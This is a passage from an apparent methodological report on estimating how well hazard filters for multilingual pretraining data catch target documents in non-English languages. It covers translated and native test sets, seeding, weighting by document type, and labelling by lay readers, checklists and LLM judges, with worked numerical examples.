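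Without measurements, a team shouldn't use a simple formula to convert a translated result into native recall. In the invented corpus, the filter catches 90% of English targets. It caught 392 of the test documents in English and 300 in translation, or 77% as many. Multiplying 90% by 77% gives an estimate of 69% for the other language, where true recall is 60%. The calculation assumes that translation affects every kind of document equally, but the test documents were easier than average, since the filter caught 98% of them in English.

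For the same reason, a low score is more informative than a high one. If the filter misses a quarter of easy documents in translation, and the translations are sound, it has a weakness in that language. A score of 97% would be weak evidence that the filter finds native forum posts, so a team would still want results on native documents.

### Checking translations without a native expert

Several recent multilingual benchmarks used checks that need no one with both fluency and expertise in the subject. The cheapest is automatic quality estimation, in which a trained model scores a translation by comparing it with the source text. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used this to check prompts for a study of whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. The prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to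 kill a Python process. GPT-4o translated them, and two quality estimators, CometKiwi and xCOMET, scored 650 translations per language:

| Language | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Arabic | 0.810 | 0.956 |
| Vietnamese | 0.794 | 0.946 |
| Thai | 0.791 | 0.935 |
| French | 0.786 | 0.964 |
| Chinese | 0.771 | 0.903 |

Yoon and colleagues argue that translation quality is unlikely to explain the differences in helpfulness they found, because those differences are far larger than the 0.06 gap between the best and worst CometKiwi scores. But the two measures are on different scales, and nobody knows how much a 0.06 drop in CometKiwi score would reduce helpfulness. The two quality estimators also rank the languages differently, with French second from the bottom on one and at the top on the other.

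They also asked native speakers to rate 50 prompts per language on a scale of 1 to 5, and published the results for Korean and Chinese. The averages were 4.38 in Korean and 4.32 in Chinese for naturalness, and 4.76 and 4.78 for fidelity to the English meaning. Native speakers thus rated the two sets of translations about equally, although Korean had the highest CometKiwi score and Chinese the lowest. This suggests that a team shouldn't use small differences in automatic scores to decide which language has the better test set. The scores are more useful for finding individual translations that are badly wrong.

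Forty-one of 50 prompts received the top score for fidelity, and no prompt received the lowest score on either scale. By the rule of three, finding none that bad in a sample of 50 is still consistent with up to 6% of the translations being that bad. In a test set of 400, that would be 24 documents. If the filter missed all 24, a measured recall of 75% on the whole set would mean a recall of 80% on the other documents. The prompts were also short, and a translator has many more chances to lose something in a long technical document.

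#### Back-translation

A second translator can turn the translation back into English, so that anyone on the team can compare it with the original. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *μ²-Bench* for questions and answers about invented people in 12 languages. They used GPT-5.4-mini to translate the text and Google's translation service to turn it back into English. Human annotators, who needed only English for this step, then checked that the meaning had survived. Hwang and colleagues also tried to prevent errors by giving the translator a definition and an approved translation of each key term. For example, a definition makes it much less likely that "stroke" in a leaflet on heart disease will be translated as a swimming term.

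Back-translation can miss English terms left untranslated, the most troublesome error in a filter test. If the German version still contains "beta blocker" in English, the term comes back unchanged and the two English texts match perfectly. The translations that are easiest to catch with an English blocklist therefore score best on this check. To help catch this error, the team can search each translation for English blocklist terms and ask a fluent reader whether a native writer would have used them.

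Back-translation is also useful as a control. The team can run the filter on the back-translated English versions of the 95 documents that it caught in English but missed in German. If it catches 88 of them, their content probably survived the translation and the German wording caused the misses. The other 7 may have lost content in the translation into German, or the translation back into English may have damaged them.

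Yoon and colleagues used a similar control, but to check whether a judge model's results depended on the language of the answers. The judge had compared pairs of answers in Chinese, Korean and Thai, and they repeated the comparisons after translating the answers into English. Over 2,700 comparisons, the safety-trained model's win rate changed only from 58.7% to 58.1%, although it moved by up to 7 points for some combinations of model, language and benchmark. This suggests that language did not affect the judge's results much. The team had not back-translated the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prompts were sound.

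#### Fluent lay readers

People who read both languages but know no biology can spot missing paragraphs, nonsense sentences, changed numbers and a style that no native writer would use. They are less reliable on specialist terms, where a wrong word may look as plausible to them as the right one.

The readers should check all 400 translations without knowing which ones the filter caught. If they check only the 100 it missed, they will remove faulty translations from the misses but leave them among the catches, which biases recall upwards. For example, if 20 of the 100 misses and 30 of the 300 catches are faulty, dropping all 50 gives a recall of 270 / 350, or 77%, while dropping only the 20 faulty misses gives 300 / 380, or 79%. At two minutes each, checking all 400 takes about 13 hours.

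### Building a test set in many languages

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, show that machine translation and automatic checks can scale to a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of which they class as low-resource. Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, and they tested whether knowledge removed in one language remains available in others. The English source material includes questions about fictitious authors, short stories and biographies.

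To choose a translator, they had a judge model, GPT-5.4, compare each of nine candidates with NLLB-200, an open translation model, on question-answer pairs in up to 40 languages. The judge did not know which translation was which. They chose GPT-5.2-chat, which won 94.8% of its comparisons. The judge rated it above NLLB in all 40 languages, with the largest advantage in fluency. Part of that advantage may be bias, because both the judge and GPT-5.2-chat come from OpenAI, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agree more often. They also instructed the translator not to leave English clauses untranslated, and a team testing a hazard filter could usefully do the same.

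Skow and colleagues point out that a translation can beat NLLB's and still be poor, so they combined several automatic signals: CometKiwi scores, the same scores relative to NLLB's translations, how closely a back-translation matched the original in wording and in meaning, and the share of pairs for which translation failed or gave malformed output. They excluded from training any language that was an extreme outlier on at least two measures, which removed only Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian.

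This screen catches very bad translations but lets many mediocre ones through. The median CometKiwi score across languages was 0.77, and no language fell below the outlier threshold of about 0.30. In 19 languages, more than half of the pairs failed the back-translation step, but this did not count towards exclusion. That leniency may be justified, because NLLB did the back-translation and may itself be poor in those languages. This makes it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the translation or the check, particularly when a team has no one to ask who reads the language.

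Skow and colleagues also built a smaller set from 100 news documents with human translations in English and seven other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. Running a filter on human and machine translations of the same documents could show how much the result depends on the translator. If the filter catches 70% of one and 82% of the other, the 12-point gap gives a rough idea of how much machine translation distorts the larger test. Comparing two machine translators is cheaper, but both may tend to keep English terms, and the comparison would not reveal that.

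Wording matters as well as language. Skow and colleagues rewrote English questions in up to 25 ways, such as changing the word order or replacing words with synonyms, and translated seven kinds of rewrite into 40 languages. A team testing a filter could have a model rewrite each document in everyday words before translating it, to imitate the forum posts that a test set of research papers leaves out. The team could then report recall separately for each style.

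### Stand-in topics

Translating and checking are much easier with a harmless stand-in topic, like the medical text that *DETER* and Rathi and Radford used. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, used high-school chemistry questions from an existing multilingual exam benchmark as the knowledge to remove, and history and law questions as the knowledge to keep.

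Invented facts, such as those about fictitious people in the benchmarks by Hwang and colleagues and by Skow and colleagues, suit unlearning research. A model cannot have known them beforehand, so the researchers control exactly what it learns and forgets. They suit a filter less well, because a filter detects subjects rather than individual facts. School chemistry is closer to what a filter must recognise, but the team would need lessons, articles and forum posts about it, because exam questions do not resemble a web corpus.

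The history and law questions are also worth copying, because a filter that removed every German document would have 100% recall on a translated test set. To check for this, the team translates some non-target documents, including some on neighbouring subjects, and runs the filter on both versions. If it flags 8 of 400 harmless documents in English and 120 in German, part of its German recall comes from flagging German text in general. O'Brien and colleagues found false alarms on French translation exercises, so this is a practical concern.

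Testing on a stand-in topic such as school chemistry requires a second filter, because the hazard filter should ignore that topic. The team builds the second filter the same way as the hazard filter, with an English blocklist, the same kind of classifier and the same rule for setting the threshold. If it catches 98% of the chemistry text in English and 75% in German, the team has learned that this design loses a lot of recall in German, but hasn't measured the hazard filter's recall.

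The loss could be larger or smaller for hazardous text than for school chemistry. German has its own words for many school-chemistry terms, such as "Sauerstoff" for oxygen, while more of the names in advanced biology stay the same across languages, which would help an English blocklist catch hazardous text. But multilingual models are trained on far more text about school chemistry in every language, which would help a classifier more on the stand-in. The team could check by running both tests in one or two languages where it can translate the real material securely. If the stand-in predicts the loss well in Spanish and French, there is some reason to trust it in Vietnamese, though less in a low-resource language with little text on either subject.

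### Planting documents in the raw corpus

A paired test gives the filter clean text in a known language. In a real pipeline, before the hazard filter runs, software extracts text from web pages, identifies the language, removes duplicates and discards poor writing. If the language identifier mistakes a Ukrainian page for Russian, the filter may check it against a Russian blocklist, and the paired test would not detect this error.

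Seeding tests the whole sequence. The team plants translated stand-in documents among the raw web pages, before any processing, and keeps a private list of where they are. It then runs the pipeline with the stand-in filter and checks which ones survive. Suppose it plants 400 translated leaflets about heart disease:

| What happens to the document | Planted | Removed | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded before reaching the filter | 20 | 20 | 0 |
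| Sent to the filter as the right language | 340 | 255 | 85 |
| Sent to the filter as another language | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 400 | 285 | 115 |

The filter catches 75% of the documents that arrive with the right language label, but only 25% of the mislabelled ones. Its overall recall is 70% (265 of the 380 documents that reach it), so 115 of the original 400 would end up in the training data. Improving the language identifier could help the filter catch some of the 30 mislabelled documents it missed.

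The planted documents have to look like the rest of the corpus. If they arrive as plain text while everything else has menus, advertisements and cookie notices, the early pipeline steps will treat them differently. The private list should identify them by something the pipeline doesn't read, since a hidden label in the text might affect the classifier. Before training, the team has to delete any planted documents that pass the filters so the model doesn't learn from them.

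Seeding means adding translated weapons-relevant documents to the pretraining data and measuring what share of them the filter catches. This catch rate is accurate for the translations. If text originally written in the language is harder for the filter to catch, the rate overstates how much of that text it catches. Any other translated test set has the same weakness.

### Handling sensitive translations

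If a developer wants to run the paired test on real hazardous documents, translating them is itself a security problem. Translating 400 such documents into 30 languages creates 12,000 new ones, some in languages where little comparable material may have existed. The Forum also warns about leaks through machine-translation services that nobody has vetted for such content, and says that multilingual versions of sensitive tests need more handling rules and more cleared staff.

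Yoon et al. and Hwang et al. sent their text to outside companies for translation and back-translation. This was convenient and fine for harmless material, but it is risky for hazardous documents, which a developer would do better to translate with a model on its own isolated machines. Translation quality need not suffer much. NLLB lost to every candidate in the comparison by Skow et al., but one of those candidates, DeepSeek-V3, has open weights and can therefore run locally. It beat NLLB 88.9% of the time in the 35 languages where the judge compared them.

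The filter can run in the same isolated place. A test needs only the filter's decision on each document, so the team can export a list of document numbers marked "caught" or "missed" and delete the translations when the checks are complete. Lay readers are harder to include because they would have to read the hazardous translations to check them. A developer may have to accept automatic checks alone for the hazardous set and use human readers for the stand-in set.

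General-purpose language models may also refuse to translate hazardous text. They are most likely to refuse the most blatant documents, which are probably also the easiest for the filter to catch. Suppose that the translator refuses 40 of the 400 documents, and that the filter would have caught all 40. Recall on the remaining 360 is 260 / 360, or 72%, instead of the 75% it would have been on all 400. If the team doesn't notice that the German test set contains 40 refusal messages, and the filter keeps them, measured recall falls to 65%.

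Open refusals are easy to find because they are short and their apologies are similar. Translations that leave out sensitive details or replace them with a vague summary are harder to detect. To catch these, the team can compare each translation's length with the usual length for that language and check that it keeps the numbers and names from the original. A developer can also use an internal version of its model that does not refuse, as Chen and colleagues did when they generated test documents, but outside researchers usually have no such model. Models built only for translation are less likely to refuse, but they may handle specialist vocabulary badly, so the researchers would have to check technical terms especially carefully.

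## Test documents written in the language itself

To measure a filter's recall on native writing, a team needs documents that people wrote in the language, with labels showing which are targets. Librarians, patent examiners and encyclopedia editors have already sorted millions of documents by subject, often using one scheme for many languages. If the team tests a stand-in topic, it can use those subject codes as labels. For unsorted kinds of writing, such as forum posts, it can have a language model write examples. Neither source requires new labels from a native expert.

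### Medical subject headings

The US National Library of Medicine maintains Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed list of subjects arranged as a tree. Hypertension, for example, is under vascular diseases, which are under cardiovascular diseases. A Latin American centre of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) extended MeSH into DeCS, a thesaurus that gives each subject one code and a name in several languages. DeCS contains about 735,000 terms in four languages, according to PAHO's *DeCS 2025 Edition is available* (2025). Indexers give an article around ten codes, so a Spanish and a Portuguese article about high blood pressure should share at least one.

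MESINESP, a competition held in 2020 and 2021, asked research teams to assign DeCS codes to Spanish text automatically. For the second round, Gasco, Nentidis and colleagues (*Overview of BioASQ 2021-MESINESP track*, 2021) released the titles and abstracts of 237,574 Spanish journal articles that indexers at two databases had coded by hand. They left out the Portuguese articles that the databases also hold.

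A team could test a stand-in filter for heart disease in Portuguese as follows:

1. Choose the code for cardiovascular diseases and every code beneath it.
2. Draw 400 Portuguese articles at random from those with at least one of these codes.
3. Run the filter on them. The share it removes is its recall on Portuguese medical articles.
4. Run it on 400 articles with no code from that branch, to check that it doesn't remove Portuguese medical text in general.

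The team can repeat this with English articles, though the two sets won't be paired as in a translated test. Drawing the same number of articles from each sub-branch in both languages makes the comparison fairer.

The competition also gave a hint of how well a word list works in its own language. As a baseline, Gasco and colleagues searched each text for the official Spanish names and synonyms in DeCS and assigned the code for each match. This found 37% of the codes that human indexers had given to journal articles, and only 23% of the codes it assigned were right. A filter has an easier job, because it needs only a match or two from a whole subject area. But these results suggest that translating an English blocklist by copying terms from an official thesaurus may not be enough.

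### How accurate the codes are

Indexers often disagree about individual codes. In the first round of the competition, at least two indexers coded each of 750 articles. Rodriguez-Penagos, Nentidis and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of MESINESP8, a Spanish Medical Semantic Indexing Task within BioASQ 2020*, report that the indexers shared an average of 8.7 of the 13.1 codes that any of them used per article. For the next round, the organisers kept the three indexers with the highest agreement, around 0.9 out of 1. Disagreement matters less when the team uses a whole branch, because two indexers who choose different headings for a kind of heart disease still agree that the article is about heart disease.

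Human indexers are quite accurate on common, clear-cut categories. According to *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs*, they missed about 3% of randomised trials and wrongly gave that label to about 5% of articles. But in the cases the paper lists, between 8% and 47% of the uses of narrower codes were wrong. The 8% comes from *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, which looked at articles that software had coded under *Malus*, the apple genus. Many of the mistakes came from figures of speech.

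Wrong codes make recall look too low, just as faulty translations do. If 8% of the 400 Portuguese articles aren't about heart disease and the filter rightly keeps them, a true recall of 75% will be measured as 69%.

Missing codes are a more serious problem, because they can make recall look too high. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 711 English records the National Library of Medicine had indexed by algorithm, 43% had no code for a significant concept. An article about caregivers of people with impaired vision, for example, had no code for impaired vision. Suppose there are 500 Portuguese articles about heart disease and an algorithm gives only 400 of them a heart code. The filter catches 300 of those 400, but only 40 of the 100 that the algorithm overlooked, because both rely on familiar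 terms. Measured recall is then 75%, although true recall is 68%. This is verification bias again, with the indexing software in place of the blocklist.

The library replaced that algorithm in 2024 with a neural network that performs markedly better, but Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* that about a third of records still need human correction. Automatic coding in Spanish was even weaker in 2021, when the best system in the competition scored an F1 of 0.48 on journal articles. In many of the other systems' errors, and probably many of its own, the software chose the heading directly above the right one. Most of these would not count as errors in a test on a whole branch. A team should still use human-coded records wherever it can.

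### Patents and encyclopedias

Patent offices use the International Patent Classification, which gives an invention the same code whatever language the patent is in. Gasco and colleagues collected 65,513 Spanish-language patents under two of its codes, one for the therapeutic activity of compounds and one for medicines with organic active ingredients. That is far more than a recall test needs. But companies often file the same invention in several countries, so many of these patents may be translations. The team should check where each patent was first filed before treating it as originally written in Spanish.

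Encyclopedias cover more languages. Wikipedia links articles on the same subject across its language editions, so the team can list English articles about heart disease and follow the links to their Vietnamese counterparts. The links show only that the subjects match, and the Vietnamese article may be three sentences long or a translation of the English one. The smallest editions may have no article, and DeCS doesn't cover their languages either, since its four languages are all widely spoken. Native material is therefore scarcest in the languages where the filter is probably weakest. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* describes the same shortage in quality filtering, where many languages lack enough good native text to train a robust classifier.

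### Why a subject code is not a hazard label

A subject code identifies a document's topic, but a hazard definition usually depends on what the document would enable a reader to do. Suppose a definition covers only texts that explain how to take heart drugs. Of 400 articles coded for heart drugs, 120 fit the definition, and the rest discuss prices, history or laboratory chemistry. The filter removes 90 of the 120 and 10 of the others. Its recall is 75% (90 of 120), but a team that treated every coded article as a target would calculate 25% (100 of 400).

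Codes therefore work only for a stand-in topic that the team can define as everything under a branch. They can't replace labels for the hazard filter itself, but they could help an expert find documents worth reading.

New codes also arrive after the events they describe. Indexers coded the training articles with the coronavirus terms available in 2020, but coded the test articles with the more specific terms due in 2021. The new terms applied to 119 of the 491 test articles. A team that searched only for the new codes would miss the older articles on the same subject.

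The largest gap is in style. The Spanish abstracts average about 190 words and use standard terminology, much of it derived from Latin or Greek and close to the English. An English blocklist may be no more likely to match "diastólica" than "diastolisch", but a multilingual classifier will probably recognise such text more easily than a patient's account of which tablets to take. Recall on coded articles is best read as recall on formal native writing.

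### Documents that a language model writes

No library indexes forum posts, so the team could ask a language model to write 400 of them in Portuguese about taking heart tablets. The team would know that all 400 are targets because it asked for them. It should use this method only for a stand-in topic, since asking a model for hazardous documents would create the material that the filter is meant to remove.

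How well a model can do this in a language that its developer doesn't officially support is unclear. The nearest evidence comes from Waldendorf, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Data Filtering using Synthetic Data from Large Language Models*. The synthetic data in the title are labels, and the sentences were real. Llama 3.1 70B, which doesn't officially support Arabic or Romanian, scored sentences from 0 to 5 for medical content in each of those languages and in English. Waldendorf and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as medical. They then trained a smaller multilingual model to imitate the scores, because running Llama over tens of millions of sentences would have cost too much. On 10,000 held-out sentences per experiment, the small model agreed closely with Llama:

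| Sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.950 |
| English counterparts of the Arabic | 92.0% | 90.5% | 0.912 |
| Romanian | 96.3% | 98.4% | 0.974 |
| English counterparts of the Romanian | 94.7% | 98.2% | 0.964 |

These high figures measure something easier than recall on web text. Llama supplied the test labels as well as the training labels, so an error that the small model learned from Llama counts as correct. The mix of sentences also made the test easier, since half of the Romanian ones came from European Medicines Agency documents and nearly half of the Arabic ones were chosen because their English counterparts contained one of 30 medical keywords.

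The small model scored all of the roughly 54 million English–Arabic sentence pairs and classed 4.7% of the English sentences and 7.6% of the Arabic ones as medical. The two sentences in each pair should mean the same thing. Unless many of the pairs are bad translations, the model either missed a large share of the medical sentences in English or wrongly classed many Arabic sentences as medical, and Llama's labels aren't enough to tell which.

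One check in the experiment didn't depend on Llama. Waldendorf and colleagues trained English-to-Arabic translation systems on a million pairs each and tested them on health texts. The system trained on pairs that a classifier had picked by their Arabic side scored 56.8 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 54.6 for random pairs. So the Arabic labels carried information about medical content, though picking pairs with the 30 English keywords gave the same score.

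*Judging Quality Across Languages* similarly uses a large model's annotations to build lightweight multilingual filters for text quality. Neither project shows that a model can write convincing text in these languages, which is harder than recognising a text's subject. Arabic and Romanian also have far more digital text than a typical low-resource language.

### Why model-written documents are easier to catch

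A model asked for a post about heart tablets will probably write about them from the first line, in complete sentences and standard spelling. A real poster might spend four paragraphs on a quarrel with the pharmacist and mention the dose once, in dialect, with the drug's name misspelt. The model's version contains many more cues for a classifier. The model may also have learned from much the same web text as the classifier, so its phrasing will tend to resemble the classifier's training data. Even in English, Chen and colleagues' synthetic test set favoured a filter that did worse on real data.

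Model-written text can have defects that don't show up in the scores. Messmer and colleagues trained their quality filters partly on a collection of AI-generated samples in many languages. They found a placeholder for unrecognised symbols in 37.1% of its Arabic samples and removed those samples.

Documents from the same model also resemble each other, so 400 of them may give only as much information as a far smaller number of independent documents. Suppose the team writes 20 prompts and generates 20 posts from each, and the filter catches all the posts from 15 prompts and none from the other 5. Recall is 75%, but the test has only 20 independent observations. The exact 95% confidence interval is 51% to 91%, whereas 400 independent documents would give 70% to 79%.

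A better method is to take a native speaker's real post about something else, such as back pain, and have the model change the subject to heart tablets while keeping the slang, spelling mistakes and digressions. Fluent readers who know no biology can then check the results by sorting a random mix of 50 real posts and 50 model-written ones. If they sort 90 of the 100 correctly, the model-written posts are still a poor imitation. Even if readers can't tell the two apart, the filter may treat them differently, because a classifier may respond to features that readers ignore.

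### Combining the results by document type

The team now has separate recall figures for translated text, formal native text and perhaps informal native text. Averaging them would be wrong unless targets were spread evenly across the types. Overall recall is each type's recall weighted by its share of the targets:

overall recall = (share of type 1 × recall on type 1) + (share of type 2 × recall on type 2) + ...

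Suppose that 40% of the targets in the invented corpus are in translated style, meaning that they read like translations from English, and the filter catches 75% of them. The other 60% are native in style, and it catches 50% of those. Then

overall recall = 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 30% + 30% = 60%

Test results can be combined only if they come from the same filter and topic. Combining the hazard filter's recall on translated documents with a stand-in filter's recall on coded articles would not give the recall of either filter.

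The shares are usually the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has a list of the targets. If the recall figures are right but the team guesses the shares wrongly, the answer moves like this:

| Assumed share in translated style | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 70% |

Misjudging the share changes overall recall by the size of that mistake multiplied by the gap between the two recalls. Here the gap is 25 points, so a 20-point mistake in the share changes overall recall by 5 points. If the filter caught 95% of one type and 15% of the other, the same mistake would change it by 16 points. Adding test documents doesn't reduce this error. With 400 documents of each type, sampling error in the example is only about 3.4 points either way, which is already smaller than the 5-point error from misjudging the share.

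Leaving out a type can do more damage than misjudging its share. Suppose that the native targets are really a mixture:

| Type | Source of test documents | Share of targets | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated style | Translated test set | 40% | 75% |
| Formal native | Articles with subject codes | 40% | 65% |
| Informal native | Model-written posts | 20% | 20% |

Overall recall is still 60%. A team with no informal documents might apply the 65% recall on formal documents to all native text and report 69% overall. If the team instead used model-written posts that were too easy to catch, and the filter caught 50% of them rather than the 20% it catches of real posts, the team would report 66%.

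The team can estimate each type's share of the targets from the documents that the filter removed, but it must correct for the filter catching some types more often than others. Of the 1,200 removed targets, 600 are in translated style, 520 are formal native and 80 are informal native. Using those proportions as the shares would give an overall recall of 67%, which is too high. Dividing each count by the recall on that type gives 800, 800 and 400. These add up to the true total of 2,000, so the overall recall is 60%.

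This replaces the guess about shares with a count, although somebody still has to confirm which removed documents are targets. The result is also very sensitive to the measured recall on the type that the filter handles worst. If the team measured recall on informal posts as 10% instead of 20%, the 80 removed posts would imply 800 targets of that type, and overall recall would fall to 50%. At 40%, they would imply 200 targets, and overall recall would rise to 67%. The count would leave out any type of which the filter removed nothing.

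## Labelling documents without a native expert

Translated test sets and subject codes come with labels attached. The documents that a filter kept do not, and every estimate of what it missed depends on somebody judging those documents correctly. A team without a native expert has to divide the work, so that one person or program deals with the language and another with the biology. There are four main ways to do this:

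| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading a machine translation | The document in English | The expert's label | The translator loses the detail that matters |
| Fluent lay reader working with an expert | The original and the expert's questions | A joint label | The reader passes over things they don't recognise |
| Lay reader with a checklist | The original and a list of yes/no questions | Answers that a fixed rule turns into a label | Targets that the questions didn't anticipate |
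| LLM judge | The original or a translation, and the written definition | A label, usually with a reason | Weak command of the language, and blind spots in common with the filter |

### An English-speaking expert and a translation

The team translates each sampled document into English on its own secure machines, and a biosecurity specialist labels the translation like any other English text. One expert can then cover every language the translator handles.

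Translation errors probably hide targets more often than they make harmless documents look like targets. If the translator drops a paragraph, takes a slang word for a heart tablet literally or turns a misspelt drug name into an ordinary word, a target looks harmless. The reverse is rarer because a recipe seldom turns into dosing instructions by accident. The expert will therefore tend to miss targets, and estimated recall will be too high. Documents in dialect or slang suffer most from these errors, and they are also the ones the filter is most likely to have kept. The quality checks for translated test sets help somewhat, but here the team has no English original to compare with.

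Translation can be poor even for widely spoken languages. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, but in the joint testing exercise described by Vij and colleagues, machine translation into Cantonese needed heavy correction because it kept switching to Mandarin. Translating from Cantonese may be easier, though a system that confuses the two languages in its output may also confuse them in its input.

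Yoon and colleagues tested how a judge model's verdicts changed when they translated answers from Chinese, Korean and Thai into English. The average verdict hardly moved, but the correlation between verdicts on the same pair of answers before and after translation was only 0.78. Many individual verdicts changed, and the changes cancelled out. Some of them may be the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Errors can cancel out in an average over 2,700 comparisons in which either answer could easily win. But a recall estimate may depend on eight targets in 100,000 documents, and if translation hides two of them, an equal and opposite error is unlikely.

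### A fluent reader working with an expert

A person who reads the language can go through the originals and consult the expert about anything doubtful. The reader translates the passage aloud, and the expert asks questions such as whether a number is a dose or a price. The reader can also explain that "the little white pills" means a particular heart tablet, which a machine translator probably wouldn't.

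The reader's first sort is the weak point. The reader sets aside most documents without asking the expert, because they are plainly about something else. But a reader who knows no biology may also set aside a target that looks like gossip about a neighbour's illness. To estimate how often this happens, the team can have the expert check translations of a random sample of the rejected documents. Targets will be very rare among these, so the sample will reveal the problem only if it is large.

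Fluent people can also be inconsistent. Vij and colleagues report that annotators in the government institutes' joint testing exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same item again, even though the institutes worked from a shared annotation guide and discussed difficult cases. Most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. During the exercise the institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers that didn't fit the categories. A team labelling web documents needs an equivalent, such as "cannot tell", so that readers don't have to guess. It should send those documents to a second reader, because dropping them would remove the hardest cases from the estimate.

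### Questions a lay reader can answer

A checklist uses the expert's time only once. The expert turns the written definition into questions about things that any fluent reader can see, along with a rule for combining the answers. For the stand-in topic of heart tablets, the questions might be:

1. Is the document really in the language we are testing?
2. Does it mention a medicine, by name, nickname or appearance?
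3. Does it say how much to take, or how often?
4. Does it describe what happened when somebody took more, took less or stopped?

A document could count as a target if the answer is yes to question 2 and to at least one of questions 3 and 4. The forum post would then count, and a pharmacy price list would not. When two readers disagree, the team can see which question they answered differently and reword it.

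The rule will miss a document that meets the definition in a way the expert didn't think of, such as a table of doses for a medicine that the text never mentions. Some definitions may also be hard to turn into a checklist, because whether a passage matters depends on technical details that a lay reader can't see. And a checklist for a hazardous subject would reveal which details are important, so the team would have to protect it as carefully as the test documents.

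The best-known evidence on what lay readers can detect comes from an audit of web text by Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*. They examined 205 language-specific collections from five public datasets. For each, a volunteer read 100 random lines and gave each line a simple code, such as correct, wrong language or not language at all. When the project had no speaker of a language, volunteers used dictionaries and internet searches. The work took anywhere from under two minutes to two hours per 100 lines. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in one dataset much of the supposed Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. (This is why the checklist begins by asking about the language.)

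Kreutzer and colleagues then compared the codes of non-proficient readers with those of proficient ones. For a dataset of single-language text, the two groups agreed on 98% of lines. For a dataset of sentence pairs, where readers also had to judge whether one sentence translated the other, average agreement was 66% with all six codes and 79% with only correct and incorrect. The 66% is hard to reconcile with the ten languages they list, which average 54% with six codes. Even with two codes, agreement ranged from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara.

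Kreutzer et al. concluded that good annotation doesn't always require proficiency in the language. The gap between the two datasets matters more for a hazard filter. People can often see that a line is in the wrong language without understanding it, but agreement fell once the question depended on meaning. Judging whether a text tells somebody how to take a drug depends even more on meaning. A checklist team would use fluent readers, who should do better than Kreutzer et al.'s non-proficient annotators, but it should still prefer questions whose answers are visible in the text.

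Since then, researchers have begun to use language models for this kind of checking. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers several examples. Umutlu and colleagues had three models rate the quality of Turkish test datasets, and the models' ratings overlapped with people's less than 80% of the time on every criterion except the use of technical terms. Rolshoven and colleagues compared a model's grades for summaries of Swiss court decisions with lawyers' grades. The rank correlation was 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points, such as whether the summary covered the relevant articles of law, and 0.07 on clarity and coherence. Both results are poor, but models, like people, seem to do better on questions with checkable answers.

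### Measuring agreement

To test a substitute labeller, the team compares the substitute's labels with an expert's on the same documents. The share of matching labels is a bad measure, because a labeller who called every document harmless would match the expert on 99.992% of random documents from the kept pile in the invented example.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that two labellers would get by chance:

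kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each labeller used "target" as often as they actually did, but at random. Suppose an expert and a substitute label the same 400 documents, and the expert calls 200 of them targets. The substitute agrees on 180 of those and on 196 of the others, so observed agreement is 376 / 400, or 94%. The expert says "target" 50% of the time and the substitute 46%, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.46 + 0.50 × 0.54, or 50%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score for the labeller who calls everything harmless.

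Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labellers. Observed agreement is the share of labeller pairs who gave a document the same label, averaged over all documents. If two of three labellers call a document a target and the third doesn't, one of the three pairs agrees. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's overall share.

Both kinds of kappa depend heavily on how common the targets are. Suppose the same substitute, which recognises about 90% of targets and 98% of other documents, labels three samples:

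| Sample | Targets | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 test documents | 200 | 94.0% | 0.88 |
| 2,000 from the second scorer's top group | 30 | 97.9% | 0.55 |
| 100,000 random kept documents | 8 | 98.0% | 0.007 |

The substitute has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity in every row, but kappa falls from excellent to almost zero. The low kappa in the last sample has some justification, because the substitute flags 2,007 documents to find 7 targets, and its labels are of little use until somebody rereads the flagged documents. However, kappa depends on both the labeller and the mix of documents, so comparing kappas between two languages is misleading if targets are more common in one sample than in the other. A team should report sensitivity and specificity separately, and if it also reports kappa, it should give the share of targets in the sample.

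### LLM judges

An LLM judge labels each document using the written definition. It can label 100,000 random documents, which no human substitute for a native expert is likely to do. But it may miss the same documents as the filter, particularly if the developer trained the filter's classifier on labels from a similar model.

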